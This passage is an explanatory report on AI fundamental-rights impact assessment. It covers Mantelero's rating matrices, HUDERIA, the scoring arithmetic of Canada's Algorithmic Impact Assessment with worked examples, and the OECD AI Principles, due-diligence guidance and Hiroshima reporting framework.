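The team rates each of these as low, medium, high or very high. It combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity, then combines likelihood and severity into the rating for that right. For each combination, the team reads the result from a matrix, a grid with one rating along the side and the other along the top. Mantelero prefers four levels partly because they make it harder for assessors to settle on the middle.

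The team should measure exposure as a share of the people at risk, not as a headcount. Mantelero gives the example of a national health system whose AI discriminates against the 5,000 people with a rare disease. A 2021 draft of the Council of Europe's method put any harm affecting up to 10,000 people in its lowest band, so this harm would have counted as small even though it could affect every patient with the disease.

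Each right keeps its own rating, and the team must not average the ratings. Legally, if a credit-scoring system discriminates, good data protection doesn't make up for it. An average could hide the discrimination. Suppose a team scored the levels from 1 to 4 and found a low risk to five rights and a very high risk to non-discrimination. The average would be (5 × 1 + 4) / 6 = 1.5, between low and medium. The calculation would also assume that the step from low to medium is as large as the step from high to very high, which nobody has measured. Mantelero therefore uses words instead of numbers and suggests showing all the ratings together on a radial graph.

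The method has begun to spread. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents a version for researchers applying for EU funding. The note "does not constitute official EU guidance", but under its checklist, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one (Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). In Catalonia, the data protection authority has released a free desktop program that rates four indicators for each right (Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

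The evidence for the method is limited. Mantelero reports positive feedback from expert workshops in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara. That suggests practitioners find it usable, but it doesn't show that two teams assessing the same system would reach the same ratings.

### The ECNL guide and HUDERIA

Mantelero's method mostly covers how to rate impacts, while other guidance deals more with how an organisation should run the assessment and what it should do with the result.

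*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the Danish Institute for Human Rights published jointly with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), is mainly for public authorities and divides the assessment into five phases. The guide calls the temptation to treat a FRIA as a checklist "inherently dangerous" and insists that the assessment inform the decision to deploy instead of justifying it afterwards. ECNL also signed the EDRi paper that criticizes the amendments.

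The guide draws on human rights impact assessment, which companies used long before the AI Act. An earlier toolkit for such assessments, by the Danish Institute for Human Rights (2016), has five phases: planning and scoping, data collection and baseline development, impact analysis, mitigation and management, and reporting and evaluation. The baseline is easy to forget, but if a city didn't record how long appeals took before it bought a system, it can't tell whether the system has made them slower.

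The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA, which also covers democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is not binding, and both public bodies and companies can use it. It has four elements:

1. In a context-based risk analysis, the team describes the system and looks for risk factors in its purpose, its design and the way the organisation will deploy it. It then maps the possible harms and decides how thorough the rest of the work should be. It also considers whether AI suits the problem at all.
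2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team consults relevant people and groups to check its account of the harms and the proposed safeguards.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, it examines the harms in more detail.
4. In the mitigation plan, it sets out safeguards, remedies and a schedule of reviews.

HUDERIA's severity rating combines scale, scope and reversibility, while probability is rated separately. The number of people affected therefore counts towards severity in HUDERIA but towards likelihood in Mantelero's method, so the two methods could produce different results from the same facts. Mantelero also criticised the 2021 draft of HUDERIA, not the text the Council adopted, for adding severity and likelihood into a single score with more weight on severity.

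CECU (2025), in a comparison of several models, credits HUDERIA with an option to stop the project, which Article 27 lacks. It lists among HUDERIA's limitations that some engagement tools were still in development. In February 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved supporting resources for the risk analysis (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Méthodologie et modèle*, 2026). Organisations may change the order of the elements or use only some of them, so an outsider can learn very little from a claim to have followed HUDERIA.

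### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how a rating works for the city's housing benefit system. The team begins by asking whether it needs the system, since two more caseworkers might clear the backlog. If the team goes ahead, it lists the rights at stake. One is the right to an effective remedy, which in practice means that a tenant can challenge a refusal before an independent tribunal in time for the result to matter.

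The next step is to work out how the system could damage that right. The city refuses 3,000 applications a year. In 600 cases, a document is missing and the letter says so. The other 2,400 people get a standard sentence about not meeting the criteria, which gives them nothing to argue against, and then wait ten months for a hearing. The assessment should measure exposure among the 3,000 people refused, rather than all city residents.

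The team proposes several safeguards. Letters will give specific reasons, the city will hire enough appeals staff to bring the wait back to six weeks, and existing claimants will keep their benefit until the hearing. The team then rates the risk again.

| Judgement | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: vague letters and a ten-month wait | Low: specific reasons and a six-week wait |
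| Exposure | High: 2,400 of the 3,000 people refused | Low: 150 people, whose refusals rest on a score that the vendor won't explain |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **Low** |
| Gravity | High: a tenant may lose a home | High: unchanged |
| Effort | High: a late payment can't undo an eviction | Medium: existing claimants keep their benefit, but new applicants have none to keep |
| **Severity** | **High** | **High** |
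| **Risk to the right** | **High** | **Medium** |

Most of the improvement comes from lower likelihood, as it should. Mantelero notes that in human rights practice, mitigation means making a violation less likely, because softening its consequences amounts to accepting that some violations will happen. Continued payments are worthwhile, but they don't justify a slow tribunal.

The team still has to judge the remaining risk, and a rating of "medium" isn't enough. If nobody can explain to the tribunal why the system scored those 150 people as it did, the tribunal can't properly review their refusals, and they will almost certainly lose an effective remedy. The city should stop using the score in such cases and have a caseworker decide them afresh. It should also track the waiting time and the share of refusals that the tribunal overturns. If the wait starts growing again, the risks in the FRIA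 are out of date and the city has to revise it.

### Can anyone rate a right?

A lawyer might object to the whole table because the city has either denied a tenant an effective remedy or it hasn't, and "medium" describes neither. A scale may also encourage managers to trade rights off against savings.

Mantelero concedes that we can't measure how badly a credit-scoring system discriminates as exactly as we can measure the temperature of a room. The reply is that ratings only rank problems, to help a team decide what to deal with first and see whether a redesign has helped. A separate test, applied after the rating, determines whether a restriction on a right is lawful. A competing right or interest must justify the restriction, which must also be necessary and proportionate. A restriction rated as serious may still be lawful because it protects something more important.

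The case of the 150 tenants supports this reply, because their small number lowered the rating without making it any more lawful to refuse them. A court would hear a claim from even one of them. But the reply holds only if people read the ratings that way, and a busy manager could easily mistake a "medium" rating for permission. A form that records the legal conclusion separately from the rating would help.

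The ratings are also more closely tied to the law than the reply suggests. Mantelero argues that a high risk to a fundamental right is unacceptable unless a competing interest prevails. A deployer that rates a risk "high" therefore needs to justify it, while one that rates it "medium" may not think to do so. The Dutch government's model makes this link explicit. It requires a justification for serious interference with a right, due diligence for moderate interference and nothing specific for slight interference. Mantelero criticises the model for leaving out probability and for weighing rights against ordinary policy goals as though they had equal status.

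Ratings in words still involve some quantification. The city's matrix combined low likelihood and high severity into "medium", which is a decision about how far the low likelihood offsets the high severity. Another city could reasonably have chosen "high". Mantelero wants experts to adapt the matrix to each case and record their choices. The record would help an authority spot a matrix that a deployer had chosen for its mild results, but different matrices make ratings hard to compare across organisations. The two columns of the city's table are comparable because the same team filled in both with the same matrix, whereas an authority would learn much less from comparing the city's "medium" with a bank's.

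## How does Canada's algorithmic impact assessment turn answers into a risk level?

Canada's federal questionnaire adds up points for every kind of risk, and the total places the system at one of four impact levels. Mantelero's method, by contrast, keeps the ratings for different rights separate.

### The questionnaire

The official guide is the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the other federal departments. In May 2026, the tool had 65 questions about risk, worth at most 169 points in total, and 41 about mitigation, worth at most 77.

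A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase to learn which requirements to plan for, and again before the system goes into use to check that the answers match what the team built. The Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise.

The risk questions cover six areas. The examples below paraphrase the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which gives the questionnaire's full wording.

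| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Is this an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the process be difficult to interpret or explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, social assistance, immigration, policing or another listed field? |
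| Impact | 20 | 52 | Are the effects of the decision reversible? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | |

Four of the mitigation questions are about consultation and are worth up to 10 points. The other 37 are worth up to 67 points and cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, including whether people can challenge a decision and whether an audit trail records every recommendation the system makes. Many are worded "Will you" in the design phase and "Have you" in the later assessment, so a department can at first earn points for measures it has only planned.

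The software adds up the points as the team answers. Each answer option has a weight written into it, according to the README for the Government of Canada's published code, *aia-eia-js*. In the README's example, a "yes" is worth three points and a "no" is worth none. Officials choose the weights by judging how important each question is compared with the others, Kaye reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a World Privacy Forum article based partly on interviews with two of the officials in charge.

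### From points to a level

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise deduct nothing. The result is the current score.
3. Express the current score as a percentage of 169 and read off the level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0 to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50%, Level III (high) from 51 to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76 to 100%.

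Suppose a department plans a system that recommends which disability benefit applications to refuse. Using invented scores, the system gets 88 points: 12 for the project, 8 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 30 for impact and 25 for data. The department needs 62 of the 77 available mitigation points to qualify for the deduction, because the threshold is 80 per cent, or 61.6 points.

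| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 88 | 88 |
| Deduction | None | 15% of 88 = 13.2 |
| Current score | 88 | 74.8 |
| Share of 169 | 52% | 44% |
| **Level** | **III** | **II** |

A single mitigation point, from 61 to 62, therefore changes the level. A score of 61 has the same effect as zero, and 77 has the same effect as 62. The department might earn the extra point by agreeing to publish a procedure it already has, since several of the questions are about whether a document is public. The applicants' chances of a wrongful refusal are much the same with 61 points as with 62.

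Consultation counts for so few points that a department can skip it and still qualify. A department that scored zero on the four consultation questions could still earn 67 points from the other 37 questions, five more than it needs.

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its score is near the bottom of its level's range. If the software rounds to the nearest whole percentage, a raw score from 86 to 127 means Level III, and the deduction can bring only scores of 100 or less down to Level II. A system with all 169 risk points would stay at Level IV, because its score after the deduction would be 85%, which is still above the Level IV threshold.

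The Secretariat writes that "15% is deducted from the raw impact score", which most naturally means 15% of the project's own score, as in the example. It could also mean 15% of the maximum, which is about 25 points. Under this second reading, the benefit system would fall to 37% and still be at Level II, but a system with 102 raw points would be at Level II (45%) instead of the Level III (51%) it would get under the first. The README mentions combining the raw and mitigation scores but gives no formula. A worked example in the official guide would show which reading is correct.

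### What each level requires

The measures are in an appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table follows the directive's April 2023 text, except for the number of reviewers, which comes from the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

| Measure | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
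| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system may decide without direct human involvement | As at Level I | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | As at Level III |
| Explanation | A general explanation, published | At least a general explanation, published | An explanation to the client with any refusal of a benefit or service | As at Level III |
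| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | As at Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff have completed them |
| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head, its most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

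The step from Level II to Level III matters most for the people affected, because a person has to make the final decision at Level III and above, while the system can decide alone at lower levels. In the example, the 62nd mitigation point removes the requirement for a person to look at a refusal before it is sent.

Two reviews of the directive differ on whether Level II requires individual explanations. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, describes the directive as it stood in 2022, when Levels II to IV all required an explanation for people refused a benefit or service. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists individual explanations only under Levels III and IV.

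That review led to amendments in June 2025. It proposed a notice to clients at every level, approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II, and a way for staff to override systems that decide alone, among other changes. It also proposed removing the option to publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, because journal reviewers were unlikely to examine the ethics as well as the technology. In May 2026 the Secretariat's guide still listed peer review and human involvement as examples of requirements that become stricter at higher levels.

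Whatever the score, every department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system's results, and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

Mitigation measures that the department reports in the questionnaire can earn the 15% deduction and lower the level. The level then determines which measures in the table apply, and carrying those out doesn't change the level. For example, a Level III system stays at Level III even if an official makes the final decision in every case. Only a new assessment, with updated information about the project, can change the level.

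The mitigation questions cover recourse, bias testing and monitoring, which the directive requires at every level, so a department can presumably earn part of its deduction by doing what it already had to do. The questions and the directive also both cover staff training. A department that trains its staff because the system is at Level III may therefore get credit for it when it completes the questionnaire again.

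### Weights and unknown answers

Questions about data are worth 55 points in total, more than the 52 for questions about impact. Some data questions directly concern harm to people, such as whether the training data are biased. Others are closer to ordinary IT risk, such as whether the system connects to other systems or takes input from a sensor.

Because of the weights, a system could score the maximum in both the impact and decision areas and still be at Level II, where it can decide without a human. That score takes about the worst possible answers on rights, health, income and reversibility, but it comes to 60 points, or 36% of the total. If the system scored nothing elsewhere, it would need about 26 more points to reach Level III, all from areas that have less to do with what happens to people. Such a system is unlikely in practice, since almost anything that does this much damage to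 people also uses their personal information, but the case is still a fair test of the formula.

The Secretariat tells teams to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team that isn't sure it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. But it is lenient for risk questions, because a team that hasn't found out whether its algorithm will be hard to explain gets a lower score than a team that has found that it will.

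The rule makes some sense at the start of the design phase, when much about a system is unknown. If every gap counted as the worst case, a modest project could be sent to the Treasury Board. The later assessment should fill the gaps, but the rule applies there too, when the department has no good excuse for not knowing. It would be better to reverse the rule for risk questions just before launch, so that an unknown answer raises the score and the team has a reason to find out.

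The 2025 questionnaire improves on this for a few questions. A team can answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data are representative or biased, and has to explain why. The published wording doesn't include the points for each answer, so it is unclear whether "unsure" counts as a risk.

Peer review is the main check on answers that are too favourable. In its guide, the Secretariat recommends allowing about one to three months for a review and expects reviewers to declare any conflict of interest. Their first task is to compare the answers with the evidence and confirm the level. If the answers need correcting, the reviewers should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. Level I systems don't get a peer review, so this check can't catch overly favourable answers that put a system at that level.

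Level I systems aren't necessarily trivial. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officers prioritise claims gave a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, using an earlier version of the questionnaire. Even without a deduction, the system was at Level I, so the department didn't have to notify clients or get a peer review. The score may well have been right, but the department didn't need an outside expert to confirm it.

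### Closed questions

Many of the questions are closed because the formula can only use answers that can be counted. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. They found "seemingly subjective" yes/no questions with no room to elaborate, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high. The assessment included little on why the system might go wrong, and its mitigation questions covered whether the department had documented processes but didn't require details of the design. They concluded that the assessment might work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp".

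The 2025 revision addresses part of this criticism. It removes the question about very high stakes. Teams now describe the model they are using and why they chose it, and many closed questions include a box where teams can give their reasons. A team that rates the effect on people's rights must describe how it reached the rating and which human rights frameworks it considered.

These descriptions should help peer reviewers and members of the public who read the published assessment. They probably don't affect the risk level, because the code assigns points only to answer options, so a careless description under "moderate" would score the same as a careful one.

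Some of the closed questions also require a great deal of judgement. The team rates the effect on rights and freedoms by choosing one of four options, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". A fundamental rights impact assessment may need many pages to reach a similar conclusion about a single right. If testing has shown that the system works less well for some groups than for others, the team also answers yes or no to whether the difference is justified, a question that a court might spend days considering.

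Mehta and colleagues' complaint about documented processes also still applies. A department can report that it has a procedure for testing data for bias and has made it public, without reporting what the tests found. The impact questions do cover differences in performance, but the mitigation questions about data quality are mostly about whether a process exists.

### How the tool has changed

The first version of the assessment had around 57 questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. A later version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had around 80, and there are now 106. The official estimate of the time needed was "at least 35 minutes" for about 60 questions in 2019, according to OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019), and it was the same for about 80.

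The government launched the directive in March 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020. It amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2021 amendments mainly strengthened transparency and quality assurance. The later amendments made more changes to the questionnaire.

Bitar and colleagues, who worked on AI policy at the Secretariat, wrote the review behind the 2023 amendments and acknowledged gaps in the directive. It covered only services to people outside government, so it didn't apply to the software that departments had begun to use in hiring. Departments had to test their data for bias, but not the model. The directive also lacked a proper check on whether a department had a good reason to automate.

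The 2023 amendments widened the scope and extended bias testing to models. New questions covered the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. A team now reports whether it considered doing the job without automation, and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system. These questions are useful because, at least in the design phase, a department can still change its mind.

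The next review began in 2024, when the tool had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The review aimed to improve the assessment of human rights and the protection of people with disabilities, and to fill gaps in the questionnaire. Teams now also report whether any of the system's variables could stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Other additions cover people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and complaints about the existing service.

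The final text omits a proposed question about whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. This is close to the most important question, though a project team would rarely answer "no" about its own project.

The Secretariat also proposed that a different directive include a list of unacceptable uses, such as relying on emotion recognition to make decisions without human oversight. The scoring method doesn't automatically rule out any system, and even one with the maximum score goes to ministers for approval.

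### Adding up different harms

The officials argue for a shared questionnaire because the government can't sensibly impose the same checks on a tool that sorts a backlog and a tool that helps decide who may enter the country. Dawn Hall, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, described the score as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. Without a score, each department would choose its own level of scrutiny, and most would have a reason to choose a low one.

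Canadian departments using the same version of the tool also all have the same questions and weights, whereas in Mantelero's method experts adapt the rating matrix to each case. The advantage of a common formula is that a department can't quietly choose a milder one, though it can still answer too generously. The code is open source, so anyone can inspect the weights or reuse the tool.

Hall and her colleague Benoit Deshaies also told Kaye that assessments are better when lawyers and subject specialists work on them with IT staff, who often did the early ones alone. Deshaies thought the quality had improved over five years. Departments published 22 assessments in that time, nearly half of them on immigration systems, such as one that triages work permit applications. A common form plausibly gives such teams something to work on together. But Hall and Deshaies are judging a scheme they run,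 and better answers wouldn't show that the weights are right.

Kaye is more sceptical of scores. Errors and misreadings can create new risks, especially where guidance is poor, and expressing a legal concept as a number can remove its context. Kaye's example is disparate impact, which covers rules that look neutral but disadvantage a group. Developers have tried to reduce it to a simple formula, with poor results.

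A more basic objection to the arithmetic is that its weights rest on judgement. Because the points are added together, officials had to decide how much an irreversible decision should count relative to a connection with another computer system, and it is hard to see what measurement could prove them right. Mantelero's objection to averaging also applies to adding, since a good answer in one area can make up for a bad one in another.

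The total also doesn't show what kind of problem a system has. The disability benefit system got 30 of its 88 points for impact. Another system might get only 8 points for impact but still reach 88 because it handles sensitive data from many sources and an outside company built it. Both systems would be at Level III, so a person would have to make the final decision. That requirement is a sensible protection for benefit applicants, but it does little to protect against a data leak in the other system.

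These objections are strong if the score is meant to measure risk, but weaker if it is meant to set how much checking a system gets, as Hall's account suggests. A rough ordering may be enough to set the amount of checking, provided most mistakes result in too much of it. The present rules can result in too little checking, because a low data score can offset a very high impact on rights and an unknown risk counts as a small one.

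A minimum level would deal with the worst cases while keeping the shared questionnaire. For example, any system could go to at least Level III, whatever its total, if the team rates its effect on rights "very high" and its decisions are difficult to reverse. The questionnaire already covers both, so departments wouldn't have to supply new information.

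## What do the OECD principles commit governments and companies to?

Unlike Canada's directive, which covers one government's own systems, the OECD's AI Principles cover AI of every kind, in companies as well as governments. They have no questionnaire, score or required safeguards. The principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted it in May 2019, after preparatory work by more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society.

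### Five principles and five recommendations

The principles mainly address "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in a system's life, including the organisations that deploy it.

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law: respect these, including fairness and privacy, throughout the system's life, and build in safeguards such as human oversight.
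3. Transparency and explainability: make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the output.
4. Robustness, security and safety: make sure the system works properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and that people can override, repair or retire it.
5. Accountability: answer for how the system works and for the other four principles, keep traceable records, and manage risks at every phase.

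Most of this overlaps with the EU's seven requirements. The OECD text differs in having a second part, with five recommendations to governments:

1. Invest in AI research and development.
2. Foster the data, computing power and other infrastructure that AI needs.
3. Shape a policy environment that supports AI and works across borders.
4. Train people for AI and help workers whom it displaces.
5. Cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

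These recommendations aim to promote AI at least as much as to control it. None involves a government banning a use of AI or setting up a regulator. The closest is the advice to review and adapt existing rules "as appropriate", and its stated aim is to encourage innovation and competition.

The OECD revised the principles in 2024, largely in response to generative AI. It added misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability to the topics they cover, and specified what information AI actors should provide. It also added that there should be ways to override or shut down a system that behaves badly, and moved the text on traceability and risk management into the accountability principle.

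Forty-two countries adopted the principles in 2019 (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019). By July 2021, 46 governments had adhered to them (White & Case, *AI Watch*). The OECD has 38 members, so some of these "Adherents" are outside it. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation, but welcoming a text is a weaker step than adhering to it.

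### Legal status and follow-up

The OECD AI principles are part of a Recommendation, which is a political commitment with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to implement it. OECD Decisions, by contrast, legally bind every member that doesn't abstain. The Recommendation commits companies to even less than governments, because only governments adhere to it. It "calls on" AI actors to follow the principles.

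An OECD committee must report on implementation by May 2029, five years after the latest revision, and then at least every ten years. Its 2024 report concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation. Between reports, the main source of information is the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website launched in 2020 with a database of national policies that governments can update themselves. An entry shows that a policy exists but is weak evidence that it works. The site now also has an index of countries' progress, but countries face no penalty for ranking low.

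People may also be able to complain about a company under the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Governments that adhere to these guidelines set up National Contact Points, offices that promote them and handle complaints about companies. For example, a trade union could take a case to a contact point if it believes that a multinational uses a CV-sorting tool that discriminates, and that the company never looked into the risk. The contact point would typically offer mediation and publish a statement on the outcome, but it can't fine the company or award damages.

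A complaint has to rest on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, because the AI Principles have no complaint procedure. Since the guidelines are for multinationals, they generally wouldn't cover a complaint about a city's benefits system. The OECD suggests that the national contact points that handle complaints can use its new due-diligence guidance for AI when they consider alleged violations, which may give that voluntary guidance some indirect force.

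### One definition in several instruments

Other bodies have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system with small changes, which is the clearest evidence of the OECD's influence. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The OECD rewrote the definition in November 2023.

| Instrument | Objectives | How the system produces outputs | Outputs named | Autonomy and adaptation |
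|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Makes them | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Designed for "varying levels of autonomy" |
| NIST framework, 2023 | "A given set of objectives" | Generates them | As in OECD 2019 | As in OECD 2019 |
| OECD, from November 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Infers from its input how to generate them | Adds "content" | A separate sentence says that systems vary in both |
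| EU AI Act, 2024 | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 | Designed for "varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 | As in OECD 2023 |

The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers chatbots and image generators. "Implicit" objectives matter for the same systems, because much of what they are trying to achieve comes from training data instead of written instructions. "Infers" arguably narrows the definition. If an official writes a spreadsheet formula that ranks housing applications by income and family size, the spreadsheet produces recommendations but doesn't infer how to produce them.

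The AI Act's definition of AI differs from the OECD's mainly by including autonomy as a requirement, while the OECD only notes that systems vary in it. The Act explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, so a company could argue that a program with none is outside the Act. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so it doesn't have to keep learning to count as AI.

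### What an assessor would have to add

A shared definition settles what counts as AI, but an assessor also needs to know what would count as a failure. The accountability principle, for example, asks AI actors to ensure traceability for datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can analyse a system's outputs and answer questions about them. To test a hospital's CV-sorting tool against that sentence, an assessor would have to add at least six things (the figures are invented):

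1. A responsible party. The hospital and the vendor are both AI actors, so something has to settle which of them answers a rejected applicant.
2. A list of records, such as the CV, the version of the model, the score, the cut-off and what the recruiter did next.
3. Time limits. The hospital might keep the records for two years and answer questions within ten working days.
4. A procedure. The assessor could choose 50 rejected applicants at random and ask the hospital to reconstruct each decision.
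5. A pass mark, such as 48 successful reconstructions out of 50.
6. A consequence, such as suspending the tool until the logs are complete.

Reasonable people could disagree about every item. If the hospital reconstructs only 45 decisions, it can still say that it respects the principle, because the principle requires traceability only as "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". The AI Act fills some of these gaps, for example by setting a minimum period for keeping logs.

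Even if the hospital could trace all 50 rejections, the test would cover only part of the principle. It might then find that the tool had marked down every applicant who took maternity leave. The principle also makes AI actors accountable for the other four principles, so the assessor would need similar tests for fairness, safety and the rest.

### The due-diligence guidance

The OECD has since added some detail in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is based on the work of a group of over 100 representatives (OECD, 2026). Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives the release date as 19 February 2026. The guidance is voluntary and aims to help multinational companies apply both the AI Principles and the guidelines for multinationals.

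The guidance covers more of the supply chain than most frameworks do. It addresses suppliers of data, computing power and capital, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies in any sector that use them. All of them should follow six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track the results.
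5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide or cooperate in a remedy where appropriate.

The practical examples under each step are much closer to being checkable. The OECD suggests that companies keep an up-to-date register of their AI systems, document who is responsible for managing risks, and complete a short questionnaire for every new system so that risky ones get a fuller assessment. An assessor could ask the hospital's vendor for its register and check whether it includes the CV-sorting tool. The guidance also advises companies to set thresholds for low, medium and high risk, but lets them decide what those thresholds are.

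Each step comes with a table of related provisions in other frameworks, including the NIST framework and the AI Act. Companies can use the tables to avoid duplicating work, though the OECD warns that the provisions are not equivalent and that the guidance does not show companies how to comply with the law. The OECD believes the guidance adds most on consulting the people affected and on remedies, which it finds other frameworks cover less thoroughly.

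In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for a stronger text, considers the guidance useful but is disappointed that it doesn't identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD chose a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the document wouldn't go out of date, and each company picks its own priorities. This makes it easier for a company to avoid discussing its most serious risk. The OECD could have met both concerns by publishing a list of common risks and updating it regularly.

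### The Hiroshima reports

Companies can choose to report to the OECD through a scheme separate from the due-diligence guidance, which doesn't require reporting. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor use of the code, and the resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025.

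The first version of the questionnaire had 39 mostly open-ended questions on seven themes, including how an organisation identifies risks, handles security, labels AI-generated content and governs itself. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages, and found the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates, and often did not distinguish current practices from plans. The answers were vague partly because many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how it did it.

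Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, combines tick-boxes with written explanations and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. This makes answers easier to compare. But Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, point out that it still has no question about which risks organisations face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe an impressive process for managing risks without naming any specific risk.

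By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school reported in both years. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency when version 2.0 came out, so encouragement from a government probably helps. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November, while others, such as Mistral AI and SoftBank, had not. The OECD accepts reports continuously and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis (OECD's *Inside AI risk management*).

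The OECD doesn't check whether the reports are true. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm only that the reporting organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list if it gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but a journalist, a court or an employee would probably have to find the problem first.

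### Do principles delay rules or prepare for them?

Critics say that principles let governments and companies take credit for ethics without accepting any obligations. Companies' public disclosures give this criticism some support. In early 2026, Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the top 100, 32 acknowledged none, almost seven years after the OECD had called on all AI actors to be transparent and manage risks. This is evidence about disclosure rather than conduct, since a company may manage a risk without writing about it, but outsiders then can't tell whether it does.

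Defenders reply that countries have to agree on terms before they can agree on rules. Saeri and colleagues describe climate reporting as a precedent. Companies first disclosed emissions in whatever format they liked. A task force then published a common framework in 2017, and mandatory standards later incorporated it. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

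The British case is better evidence for mandatory reporting than for a shared vocabulary. The rule dates from 2013, before the task force's framework existed, and emissions fell after reporting became compulsory. But companies could comply partly because they already had a shared method for counting emissions. AI has no equivalent unit of measurement, and the Hiroshima reports have not yet produced one.

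The AI Act also supports a weaker version of the reply. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques, but the rest of its definition closely followed the OECD's 2019 wording. Legislators later dropped the list and adopted wording close to the OECD's 2023 definition. Because other governments already accepted the OECD's vocabulary, a company can more easily work out whether the same product counts as AI in several places. The Act's duties, however, came mostly from EU product law.

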